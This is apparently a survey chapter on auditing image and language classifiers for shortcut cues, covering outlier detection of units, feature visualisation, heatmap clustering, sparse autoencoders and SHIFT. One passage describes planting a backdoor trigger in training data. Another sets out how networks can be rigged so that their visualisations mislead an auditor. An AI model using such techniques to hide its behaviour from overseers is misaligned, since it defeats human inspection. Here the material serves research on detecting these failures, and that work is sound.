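In a controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, then used outlier detection to try to pick out the ten digit outputs from all 210. Averaged over five detection algorithms, the AUROC was 89 with the pairwise distance and 76 with the layer-wise one. The layer-wise result ranged from 61 to 87 depending on the algorithm. The highest score came from Local Outlier Factor, the algorithm they went on to use, which flags points whose surroundings are much sparser than those of their neighbours. The same pairwise and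 layer-wise distances computed from real images averaged 90 and 87, and a simple correlation between the units' activations on real images averaged 80.

This test was easy because white digits on black look like nothing else in the data. The digits are also the intended concept for their classes, so the test shows that DORA can find unusual units but not that such units detect cues.

The results on three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, are more relevant. In each network, some of the flagged units had synthetic images containing shapes like Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for writing, but earlier work had linked its "carton" class to Chinese watermarks. To check what the units detect, Bykov and colleagues pasted random characters onto photographs. In ResNet18, the activation of one flagged unit separated the marked photographs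 from the originals with an AUROC of 94. When they gave the network the synthetic images for this unit and its neighbours, it mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom", which suggests that these units influence the output.

In another network, DenseNet121, they found a unit that detects Latin text and then fine-tuned the whole network to read chest X-rays. The unit's AUROC for text was 84 before fine-tuning and 81 afterwards. The network still encoded text, but this doesn't show that it used text to make diagnoses.

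The auditor chooses in advance what share of units to flag, usually 1 percent in these experiments, so DORA flags units even in a network without shortcuts. In MobileNetV2, 4 of the 13 flagged units looked like character detectors. In DenseNet121, only 1 of 10 did, and DORA flagged the Latin text detector only when the share was raised to 3.5 percent. DORA also flagged six units in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, but the other five seemed to detect rare and harmless things.

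Synthetic images can still reveal what a unit responds to when the auditor's photographs don't include it. For example, one CLIP unit responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most are misleading, but the unit's synthetic image shows the theme.

### When the cue is common

DORA's reliance on outliers is a serious limitation. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unwanted behaviour that is widespread in a layer, because the affected units would no longer be anomalous. Watermarks are rare among the things an ImageNet network must detect, but a classifier trained on Waterbirds may have many units that respond to water or forest. Those units would be close to one another, so outlier detection would miss them and might instead flag a unit that responded only to an unusual beak.

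Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested a related assumption in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, that images containing a cue stand out from other images of their class. They added a small grey square to images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one version, they gave the square to 25 percent of the aeroplanes, as with a natural cue. In the other, they gave it to 10 percent of all images and relabelled those images "aeroplane", which made the square a *backdoor*, a trigger that an attacker plants during training.

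They then scored each image labelled "aeroplane" by how far its activations were from the average along the direction of greatest variation:

τ = ( (*a*(*x*) − *ā*) · *v* )²

where *a*(*x*) are the activations, *ā* is their average and *v* is that direction. The score found the backdoor images perfectly, with an AUROC of 100. For the natural cue it did barely better than chance. A frog labelled "aeroplane" has nothing in common with the other aeroplanes except the square, whereas an aeroplane with a square still has wings. The network may also have relied on the square less in the second case, since it didn't need it. Either way, success at finding planted triggers is little evidence that a method will find ordinary cues.

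Distances between units can be useful without the outlier assumption. Bykov and colleagues noticed that ResNet18's outputs for "broom" and "safe" responded strongly to some of the same photographs, although the two objects look nothing alike. Four of these photographs had watermarks. An auditor could search for such pairs, but would need a way to decide which classes ought to be similar, such as a dictionary of word meanings.

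### What the strongest response leaves out

All synthetic images have a further problem: a unit's strongest response may say little about its behaviour on ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed this by deliberately rigging networks. They started with a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant *k*, they then built a new unit:

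*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. During activation maximisation, *E* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer and could make every class display the image of a different class, or the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

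A second trick, which needed no classifier, added components that respond only to activations above the range photographs produce. Synthetic images usually drive units far above that range. With these components added, all 512 units in one layer produced nearly the same synthetic image, and the network's accuracy did not change. An auditor therefore can't rely on these images when the model comes from someone with a reason to hide a shortcut.

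Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified network. In each layer, they compared the activations from photographs of a class with those from the synthetic image for that class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. The synthetic image for "cat" activated the cat output, but in most layers its activations were no closer to those from cat photographs than to those from pizza photographs.

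Similarity rose in the last third of the network, where DORA is usually applied. In the output layers of eight ImageNet networks, Bykov and colleagues compared their distances with distances between the class names. The correlation averaged 0.40 for the layer-wise distance computed from synthetic images and 0.50 for the distance computed from photographs. Synthetic images thus carry information about late layers, though less than photographs do.

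Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the problem is not specific to current techniques. Suppose the auditor gets perfect results: the inputs that produce the highest and lowest activations of a unit *f*, and the values *f*ₘₐₓ and *f*ₘᵢₙ. Predicting the midpoint for every other input is then wrong by at most

(*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

They prove that no way of reading the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error if the auditor knows only that *f* is part of a neural network. For every such *f* there is another function with the same extremes on which the prediction is off by at least this much. They also prove that the auditor cannot even reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both kinds of prediction fail even for linear functions of two or more inputs.

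The dumbbell shows why. Let *d* be the evidence for a dumbbell and *m* the evidence for a muscular arm, each between 0 and 1, and consider two possible units:

| What the image shows | 0.9*d* + 0.1*m* | 0.1*d* + 0.9*m* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Arm holding a dumbbell | 1 | 1 |
| Dumbbell alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Arm alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first unit detects dumbbells and the second detects arms, but both respond most to an arm holding a dumbbell and least when neither is present, so activation maximisation produces the same picture for both. The theorems concern the worst case, and many real units may be easier to interpret. But this worst case is likely to be common with shortcuts, because a unit that uses both the cue and the concept responds most when both are present.

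Geirhos and colleagues sensibly recommend using these visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also advise combining them with images from a dataset.

### Grouping the explanations of real images

An auditor who has the training images can ask what the network used in each one and look for recurring patterns. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis for this purpose. It starts with a heatmap for each image, which they compute by layer-wise relevance propagation. This takes the score for a class and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel *p* has a relevance *R*ₚ. The relevances add up to the original score:

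Σ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

The method then links each heatmap to those most similar to it and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting graph to estimate the number of groups. A person looks at examples from each group and works out what they have in common.

Their best-known finding concerns pictures of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps fell into four groups, which centred on:

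- a horse, often with a rider
- a source tag in the corner of upright pictures
- a source tag in the corner of wide pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The classifier was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, although people often cite this as a failure of neural networks. A neural network fine-tuned on the same pictures focused on the horse and rider, and removing the tag had almost no effect on its prediction.

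That network used a different shortcut. The model required square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The analysis revealed a group of aeroplane images in which the network relied on the padding, and changing the type of padding strongly affected its output. The grouping helped the researchers see this shortcut, which they had missed when they inspected individual heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

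Anders and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet. Looking at every group in its 1,000 classes would take too long, so they ranked the classes by how clearly their heatmaps separate into groups. Classes near the top included "laptop", which contained many nearly identical pictures of one computer. They also found watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and, for the class "stole", a group of pictures in which the network relied on the heads of mannequins.

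To check the ranking, they judged by eye whether each of 103 classes had a likely cue. Many of the 20 highest-ranked classes had one, but so did a few of the 20 lowest, so a low rank doesn't rule out a cue. A distinct group also doesn't always indicate a shortcut. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups showed ordinary swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed bare male torsos, looked like a cue.

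A test with a known cue gave similarly mixed results. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, each with a fifth of one digit's images in a distinctive colour. They then coloured every image in a validation set to see whether each network had learned the colour. The networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s or 9s tended to predict the digit that had been coloured in training, and their heatmaps separated clearly. The network trained with coloured 8s also often predicted 8 for the coloured images, but its heatmaps did not separate, so the analysis missed the shortcut.

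People can also miss colour cues in a heatmap, because researchers usually add up the relevance of the red, green and blue values at each pixel before displaying it. Anders and colleagues kept the three values separate in this experiment because the total would show that the digit mattered, but not that its colour did. Heatmaps have the same limitation whenever the cue and the concept occupy the same place.

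Grouping also depends on differences between images. If every dumbbell photograph included an arm and the network used it every time, the heatmaps could form a single group with nothing unusual about it. The horse tag was easier to find because four fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) groups maps in a similar way, but only for a cue that the auditor already knows. It applies the comparison of region rankings from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* to each image separately, so that a shortcut present in only some images isn't averaged away.

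### Asking people about units, class by class

The previous methods let the auditor decide how much to inspect. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) instead hired people to make a fixed number of judgements per class. The study used the units just before the output of an *adversarially robust* network, which is trained to give the same answer when someone slightly alters an image to mislead it. Such networks are less accurate on ordinary images, but their units usually respond to things people can recognise.

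The importance of unit *j* for class *i* is its average contribution to the class score:

*I*ᵢⱼ = *wᵢⱼ* · mean of *z*ⱼ

where *wᵢⱼ* is the weight from the unit to the class and the average covers training images that the network assigns to that class. Singla and Feizi selected the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 pairs of unit and class. For each pair, five crowd workers saw the five images that excited the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to excite it further. The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer counted.

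They judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. These shares may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because the researchers chose classes on which several models did especially well or badly.

The heatmaps and altered images help when the photographs share more than one thing. In one set, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered images showed that the unit responded to the wires. But Singla and Feizi define a cue as anything that is not part of the object, which excludes wrong emphasis within the object itself. They warn that their method may also miss cues without a location in the image, such as gender or race.

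To see whether ordinary networks used these features, they added noise to the regions where the robust network's units responded and measured how much accuracy fell. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by more than 40 percent, while noise on any region of the bird reduced it by less than 5 percent. Across four standard networks, they found no significant difference between the effect of noise on spurious regions and its effect on core regions.

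### Cues that trigger the class alone

A network may use a cue without making errors because of it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for *harmful* cues, which make the network predict a class when the object is absent. They also used a robust network, but examined directions instead of single units.

For class *k*, let *ψ*(*x*) be the list of contributions that the last layer's units make to the score, each one an activation multiplied by its weight. Neuhaus and colleagues calculate the main components of variation in *ψ* among the class's training images. If *v*ₗ is one of these components and *ψ̄* is the class average, the component contributes

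*α*ₗ(*x*) = (sum of the entries of *v*ₗ) × ( (*ψ*(*x*) − *ψ̄*) · *v*ₗ )

The class score is exactly the sum of all the *α*ₗ plus a constant. Each component therefore has a known effect on the output.

The researchers took the 128 components with the most variation in each class and, starting from a plain grey image, synthesised a picture that increased *α*ₗ. They kept the ten whose pictures gave the network most confidence in the class. A machine-learning researcher then looked at these pictures, the five training images with the highest *α*ₗ, and heatmaps, and marked a component as spurious if all three pointed mainly to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, there were 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

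One of these was a bird feeder for "hummingbird", visible in 15 percent of the training images. Singla and Feizi's five most important units had not revealed it, because several of them responded to similar images. The components are orthogonal, so they tend to pick out different subsets of the training data.

Components describe variation around the class average, so they would miss a cue that contributed equally to every training image of a class, as the arm in the dumbbell example could. That cue would be entirely in the constant term, but average importance can detect it. An auditor with the weights and training images can easily compute both measures.

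To measure the harm, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for pictures that had a high *α*ₗ but did not show the object. Classifiers labeled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some labeled a feeder with bees on it as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, each showing the cue without the class object. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence in a class separates real test images of that class from these photographs. The model's score is the average AUROC, which would be close to 100 if the model ignored the cues.

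| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 63.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 85.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 91.0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 91.7 |

ImageNet-21k is a much larger collection in which some of the cues, including bird feeders, are classes themselves. Training on it first helped considerably, but several classes remained strongly affected. The scores exaggerate how often models fail in practice, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers got wrong. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, and the researchers had used its components to rank the photographs, so the selection partly explains its low score. The cues still affected the other models in the table, which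 were not among the four.

This matters to an auditor whose own model is not robust. Cues found in one network can be good candidates to check in another trained on the same data, but the auditor must still test whether the second network uses them.

### Ranking concepts by the network's mistakes

All these procedures leave people to decide which of the displayed patterns are cues. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, try to automate part of that decision using the network's mistakes:

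1. For each class, cut the images that the network assigns to it into patches and record the activations for each patch in a late layer.
2. Factor these activations into a small number of *concept directions*, ten per class for photographs, with the requirement that concepts can only be added together and never subtracted. As with a sparse autoencoder, the hope is that each direction has one meaning.
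3. For each image that the network misclassifies, move its activations *a* in the direction that reduces the error *L*:

   *a*′ = *a* − *s*∇*L*(*a*)

   where *s* is the size of the step. The network's weights don't change.
4. Score each concept by how consistently this correction switches it on in missed members of the class and off in images wrongly assigned to the class:

   *S* = ½ (*E*ₘᵢₛₛₑ𝒹 + *E*𝓌ᵣₒₙ𝓰)

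   where each *E* is a net share of images.

A waterbird photographed on land still has the features of a waterbird. If the network calls it a landbird, the missing feature is probably water, so the correction adds the concept for water. Correcting a landbird that the network has called a waterbird removes that concept. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with a score above 0.55 as cues.

They then removed these concepts from the activations of test images. As a comparison, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The table shows the effect on worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

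| Dataset | Before | Suspected cues removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, blond or not | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The improvement is clear on Waterbirds but less certain on CelebA, because the results of random removal on CelebA varied widely between runs. Both results are well below what Kirichenko and colleagues achieved by retraining the last layer, although their Waterbirds network was larger.

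Vitry and colleagues call the method label-free because nobody has to record the cue, but it requires a separate set of images with class labels, including enough misclassified ones. In their experiments, cue and label agreed in 95 percent of the training images. The audit images had the same bias, so cue and label disagreed in some of them. These images are labelled disambiguating examples, even if nobody has marked them as such. An auditor who had them could also look at the mistakes directly and might notice that the misclassified waterbirds were on land. If the data were purely ambiguous and the network made no errors, the method would have nothing to rank. The researchers suggest using stress tests or data from a different source when errors are rare.

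The method also raises false alarms. On coloured MNIST digits, it flagged an average of 1.4 to 2.1 concepts in networks trained on data where colour and digit were unrelated. Removing these concepts lowered the average worst-group accuracy from 88.3 percent to 82.4 or 75.5 percent, depending on the audit data. Removing the flagged concepts did not help networks that did rely on colour either. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the directions for colour also carried information about the digit's shape.

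The concepts flagged for Waterbirds were easy to recognise as vegetation and open water. Those flagged for CelebA correlated only weakly with gender, the recorded cue, and no correlation exceeded 0.4. They included lips, eye make-up and hairlines, each of which carries some information about gender. One concept flagged for the class "blond" showed long blond hair, but the researchers think it may represent the hair's length or shape more than its colour. A person who saw only its image patches would probably have approved the concept, because a hair-colour classifier should use hair.

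## Tracing a decision to sparse features

Individual neurons in language models are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues examined neurons in the biography classifier, starting with those that most affected its output, and could interpret essentially none of them. One seemed to respond at the start and end of sentences, and more strongly in sentences with capitals or digits, which doesn't show whether it carries information about gender or profession. So they used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then identified the features that the classifier's decisions depended on.

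### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations *x* at one place in a network and rewrites them as a sum:

*x* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ + *b* + ε(*x*)

Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of feature *i* on this input. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and ε(*x*) is whatever the sum fails to capture. A single layer of weights computes the strengths from *x*, with negative results set to zero. If *x̂* is the sum without ε(*x*), training minimises

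*L* = |*x̂* − *x*| + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to leave most of them at zero.

Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as units, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M. They trained each one on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from The Pile. In the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, an average of only 54 to 108 features were active at a time.

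People with a background in machine learning found the features easier to interpret than neurons, rating the 30 features that mattered most to the biography classifier at 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the 30 most important neurons.

The loss has no term for meaning, though. Suppose the activations for a female nurse are *u* + *v*, where *u* represents female, *v* represents nurse, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. One merged feature along *u* + *v* adds √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the activations just as well. The main constraint on merging is the autoencoder's limited number of features, since one for every combination of properties would soon use them up.

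The remainder ε(*x*) accounted for only 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations, but in a separate test on grammar, Marks and colleagues found that deleting the remainders from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A shortcut that relies on the remainder would not appear in any list of features.

### SHIFT on the biographies

Their method is called SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. On the biography classifier, it goes as follows:

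1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's correct answers on the ambiguous biographies.
2. List the features whose effect exceeds a threshold. There were 67.
3. Read what activates each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 to be irrelevant.
4. Ablate the irrelevant features by fixing them at zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the final layer on the same ambiguous biographies.

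For step 1, let *m* be the classifier's loss on a biography, −log *C*(*y*|*x*), where *C*(*y*|*x*) is the probability it gives to the right label. The effect of a feature is the change in this loss when the feature is switched off:

effect = *m*(*x* with *f*ᵢ = 0) − *m*(*x*)

Sixteen autoencoders cover the part of the network that the classifier uses, so measuring each feature separately would take a very large number of runs. A faster method estimates every feature's effect at once by multiplying the feature's strength by the slope of the loss, −*f*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*f*ᵢ. Marks and colleagues used a slower version that averages the slope at ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength.

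The slower version is well suited to a classifier that is nearly always right. Suppose the classifier favours the correct label by a score of 8, and one feature supplies 7 of that. Removing the feature raises the loss by 0.31, but the faster estimate is only 0.002 because the loss is almost flat at a score of 8. The slower version, averaging over ten points, gives 0.42, which is too high but the right order of magnitude. On ambiguous data, where a shortcut makes the classifier very confident, an auditor who relied on the faster estimate could leave the most important features off the list.

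For step 3, the researchers looked at the passages in The Pile that activated each feature most, and at the words that the language model became more or less likely to predict when they removed that feature. They removed a feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". Many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names.

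### What the list shows by itself

An audit only requires reading the list, not repairing the classifier. By the end of step 3, an auditor has good reason to distrust this classifier without having changed it or seen any examples of female professors from the dataset.

The count of 55 out of 67 makes that verdict look more precise than it is. Several weak gender features could matter less than one strong nursing feature, so adding up the estimated effects in each group would be more informative than counting features. The count also lacks a baseline. A classifier trained on all four combinations of gender and profession might also have a few gender features above the threshold, and running the same steps on one would show how many.

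The people who judged these features also knew what to look for, because they had built the dataset around gender. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the cue beforehand. Knowing it probably made little difference with pronouns, since hardly anyone would think "she" relevant to telling nurses from professors. It could matter more with a cue that seems relevant to the job, such as the name of a hospital.

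### What removing the features achieved

Marks and colleagues measured the repair on a balanced set with equal numbers of all four groups. Gender accuracy is the share of people whose gender (coded 0 for men, 1 for women) matches the classifier's answer, so 50 percent means no overall reliance on gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
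| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle: trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining matches the oracle on profession accuracy and comes within three points of it on the worst group, without using any labelled female professors or male nurses. The two rows "chosen with labels" show the results of removing the features or neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as using those labels on average, and better on the worst group. Removing neurons worked much worse even with the labels, so splitting the activations into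 features was essential.

An auditor with only ambiguous data would have seen the repair lower the classifier's accuracy. This follows from the results on the balanced set, half of which is ambiguous. A correct answer on the ambiguous half counts towards both profession and gender accuracy, and any answer on the other half counts towards exactly one of them. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 50 therefore gives the accuracy on the ambiguous half. It was 99.3 percent for the original classifier, 92.5 percent after ablation and 95.1 percent after retraining.

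To build a concept bottleneck, Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords from the task description, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and computed a direction for each from the language model. They then trained a new classifier whose only inputs are the similarities between a biography's activations and those 20 directions, so nobody has to interpret any features. Some gender information still reaches the classifier, presumably because the direction for a word like "nurse" partly encodes being female. More importantly for an audit, the method replaces the suspect classifier without showing what that classifier was doing.

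### Larger models

Pythia-70M is tiny, but *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment on two larger Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 2 and 9 billion weights. Marks and colleagues had already extended SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, but the results for Gemma-2-9B are new.

| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
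|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Oracle | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation alone now barely improves profession accuracy. It removed the reliance on gender, since gender accuracy fell to 51.6 and 52.8 percent. But by the same calculation as before, accuracy on male professors and female nurses dropped from about 99 percent to about 74 and 80. The information about profession must have survived, because a new final layer fitted to the ablated activations recovered it. The most likely explanation is that the old final layer no longer suited activations with so much removed. Retraining can therefore be skipped only in the smallest model.

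The concept bottleneck closes most of the gap to retrained SHIFT, trailing it by four points on Gemma-2-2B and about one point on Gemma-2-9B, where it does slightly better on the worst group. Someone who only wants a working classifier and can describe the task in 20 words may not need sparse features. The case for SHIFT has to rest on its ability to detect shortcuts, and accuracy after repair is only indirect evidence of that ability.

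Yin and colleagues also propose CircuitLasso, a faster way to produce the list. They take the autoencoder features of a single layer, average them over each biography, and fit a linear classifier with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. A person then reads the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds of computation compared with 908 for SHIFT, excluding the time spent reading features. With retraining, it reached 96.9 percent profession accuracy.

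The weights belong to the new sparse classifier, so the list shows which features that classifier uses. The original classifier was trained on the same labels and may well use similar features, but an auditor can't assume it does. SHIFT, by contrast, measures effects in the original classifier.

Regression can also pick up features that merely occur together. Yin and colleagues traced features through GPT-2 small, an older language model, and found a link from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They attributed the link to biased data in which the two often appear in the same sentence. One of their example sentences is "He said that himself was hungry."

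### A score for removing spurious correlations

SHIFT needs hours of human reading, so it is hard to use for comparing many autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it. The same group then made it one of eight measures in a benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. They call it *spurious correlation removal*:

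*S* = (*A*ablated − *A*biased) / (*A*oracle − *A*biased)

Each *A* is accuracy on the intended concept, measured on balanced data. A score of 0 means removing the features did not improve accuracy, and a score of 1 means it raised accuracy to the level reached by training on balanced labels. The original SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The benchmark uses four pairs of professions with gender as the cue, including surgeon and psychologist, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the cue is whether the review is positive. It removes a fixed number of features, usually 20. To choose them, it trains a probe for the cue and ranks the features by

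*I* = (*v*ᵢ · *P*) × (mean *f*ᵢ with the cue − mean *f*ᵢ without it)

where *P* is the probe's weight vector. For gender, a feature ranks high if it points the same way as the gender probe and is more active for one gender than for the other.

This makes the task much easier than an audit, because someone has already named and labelled the cue. The probe must also be trained on examples that break the correlation between gender and profession, and an auditor who had those could test the classifier on them directly. No one has to decide whether a feature is relevant to the task, as a human did in SHIFT. Karvonen and colleagues note that this way of choosing features corresponds to the "chosen with labels" comparison in the original experiment. A high score shows that an autoencoder represents the cue separately from the concept. That separation is necessary for reading a list of features,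 but it doesn't show that a reader would have recognised the cue.

Their 2024 paper includes a version closer to an audit. It ranks features by their effect on the biased classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads five passages and five promoted words for each feature and scores how strongly the feature relates to gender and to profession. After the researchers refined the instructions on 60 hand-labelled examples, Claude's agreement with people was moderate, with a Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude tended to miss real connections. Today's models would probably do better, but they would still be scoring each feature from a few passages.

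Another result in that paper suggests the biography test was easy. On Pythia-70M, removing gender features from all sixteen autoencoders raised profession accuracy from 59 to 88 percent. Removing them only at the embedding, where the model has looked up each word but not yet combined it with any other, raised it to 86 percent. So most of this shortcut consisted of individual words, and deleting "she" and "he" from the text might have worked nearly as well. With a single autoencoder of a newer type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and zeroes the rest, accuracy reached 90 percent.

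The paper also shows how easily the shortcut changes. On Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifier for professors and nurses relied mostly on profession, with 86 percent accuracy on profession and 64 percent on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues had to swap the roles and remove profession features to have something to measure. Yin and colleagues' original classifier, on the same language model and professions, relied more on gender, with 69.6 percent accuracy on profession and 79.5 percent on gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that the balance between the two depended on settings such as how many examples the classifier processes at a time.

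In *SAEBench*, autoencoders with better reconstruction were not reliably better for removing the cue. On Gemma-2-2B, removal got worse for most types as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept into many narrow features, so removing 20 leaves more of the concept behind. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, were the exception and generally improved with size. They scored best on Gemma-2-2B but had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

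A related problem is *feature absorption*. If one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", an autoencoder can reduce its penalty on active features by leaving the "mammal" feature off whenever "pig" is on. Similarly, a feature for women might stay off for certain female names that have their own features. An auditor who removed the feature for women would then leave part of the gender signal in place, and someone who read only the examples that activate the feature most strongly would not notice the missing names.

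### Does SHIFT depend on general text?

One objection to SHIFT is that its interpretations may work only because The Pile includes female professors and male nurses. The readers labelled features only by what activates them, and a feature that fires on "she" looks like a gender feature because it does so in all kinds of writing.

Marks expects that the ambiguous biographies would have been enough, and he considers it a bit crazy to suppose that a feature detects "she" only when it refers to a nurse. He sees no fundamental reason to need disambiguating examples, even for larger models and subtler behaviour. He also thinks it is fair to use a language model's own training text in the problem SHIFT addresses, since an auditor will usually have it.

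The reply can be stronger for pronouns, because Pythia's activations at any word depend only on that word and the ones before it. If a feature is active on a "she" that comes before any hint of the person's job, that activation can't depend on her being a nurse. The ambiguous biographies may well contain such cases.

But the reply covers only the interpretation of features. General text was also used earlier, to train the autoencoders, and so determined which features existed to interpret. In the female nurse example, a merged feature incurred a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. Varied text counteracts this merging because it includes female professors and male nurses, for whom a female nurse feature is no use. If the autoencoders were trained only on the ambiguous biographies, the merged feature would cover every nurse and nothing in training would favour splitting it.

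How much this matters depends on the layer. In early layers, "she" and "nurse" have different activations because they are different words, so an autoencoder could separate them even on ambiguous text. Later layers can represent the person's gender and profession together at a single word, and an autoencoder might not separate them there. Training new autoencoders on only the ambiguous biographies and repeating SHIFT would settle the question for this dataset.

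The dependence does little harm in practice when a language model comes with a large and varied collection of text. It is more serious for a network trained from scratch on one hospital's scans, because the only images available may all contain the cue.

### Circuits from a transcoder's weights

SHIFT lists features but doesn't show how one leads to another, and its estimates hold only for the inputs it ran on. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* tries to read the connections from fixed weights. The study examines vision transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches, much as a language model processes words. It replaces sparse autoencoders with a *cross-layer transcoder*. An autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place, whereas a transcoder learns to predict what each layer will compute. For layer *l*, with input *x*ˡ,

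*z*ˡ = φ(*E*ˡ*x*ˡ)  and  *ŷ*ˡ = Σ *D*ᵏˡ*z*ᵏ, summed over layers *k* ≤ *l*

The encoder *E*ˡ and the function φ produce a few active concepts *z*ˡ. The decoders *D*ᵏˡ use the concepts from this layer and all earlier layers to predict the output of the layer's *multi-layer perceptron*, the part that processes each patch separately. After training, the encoders and decoders are the same for every image.

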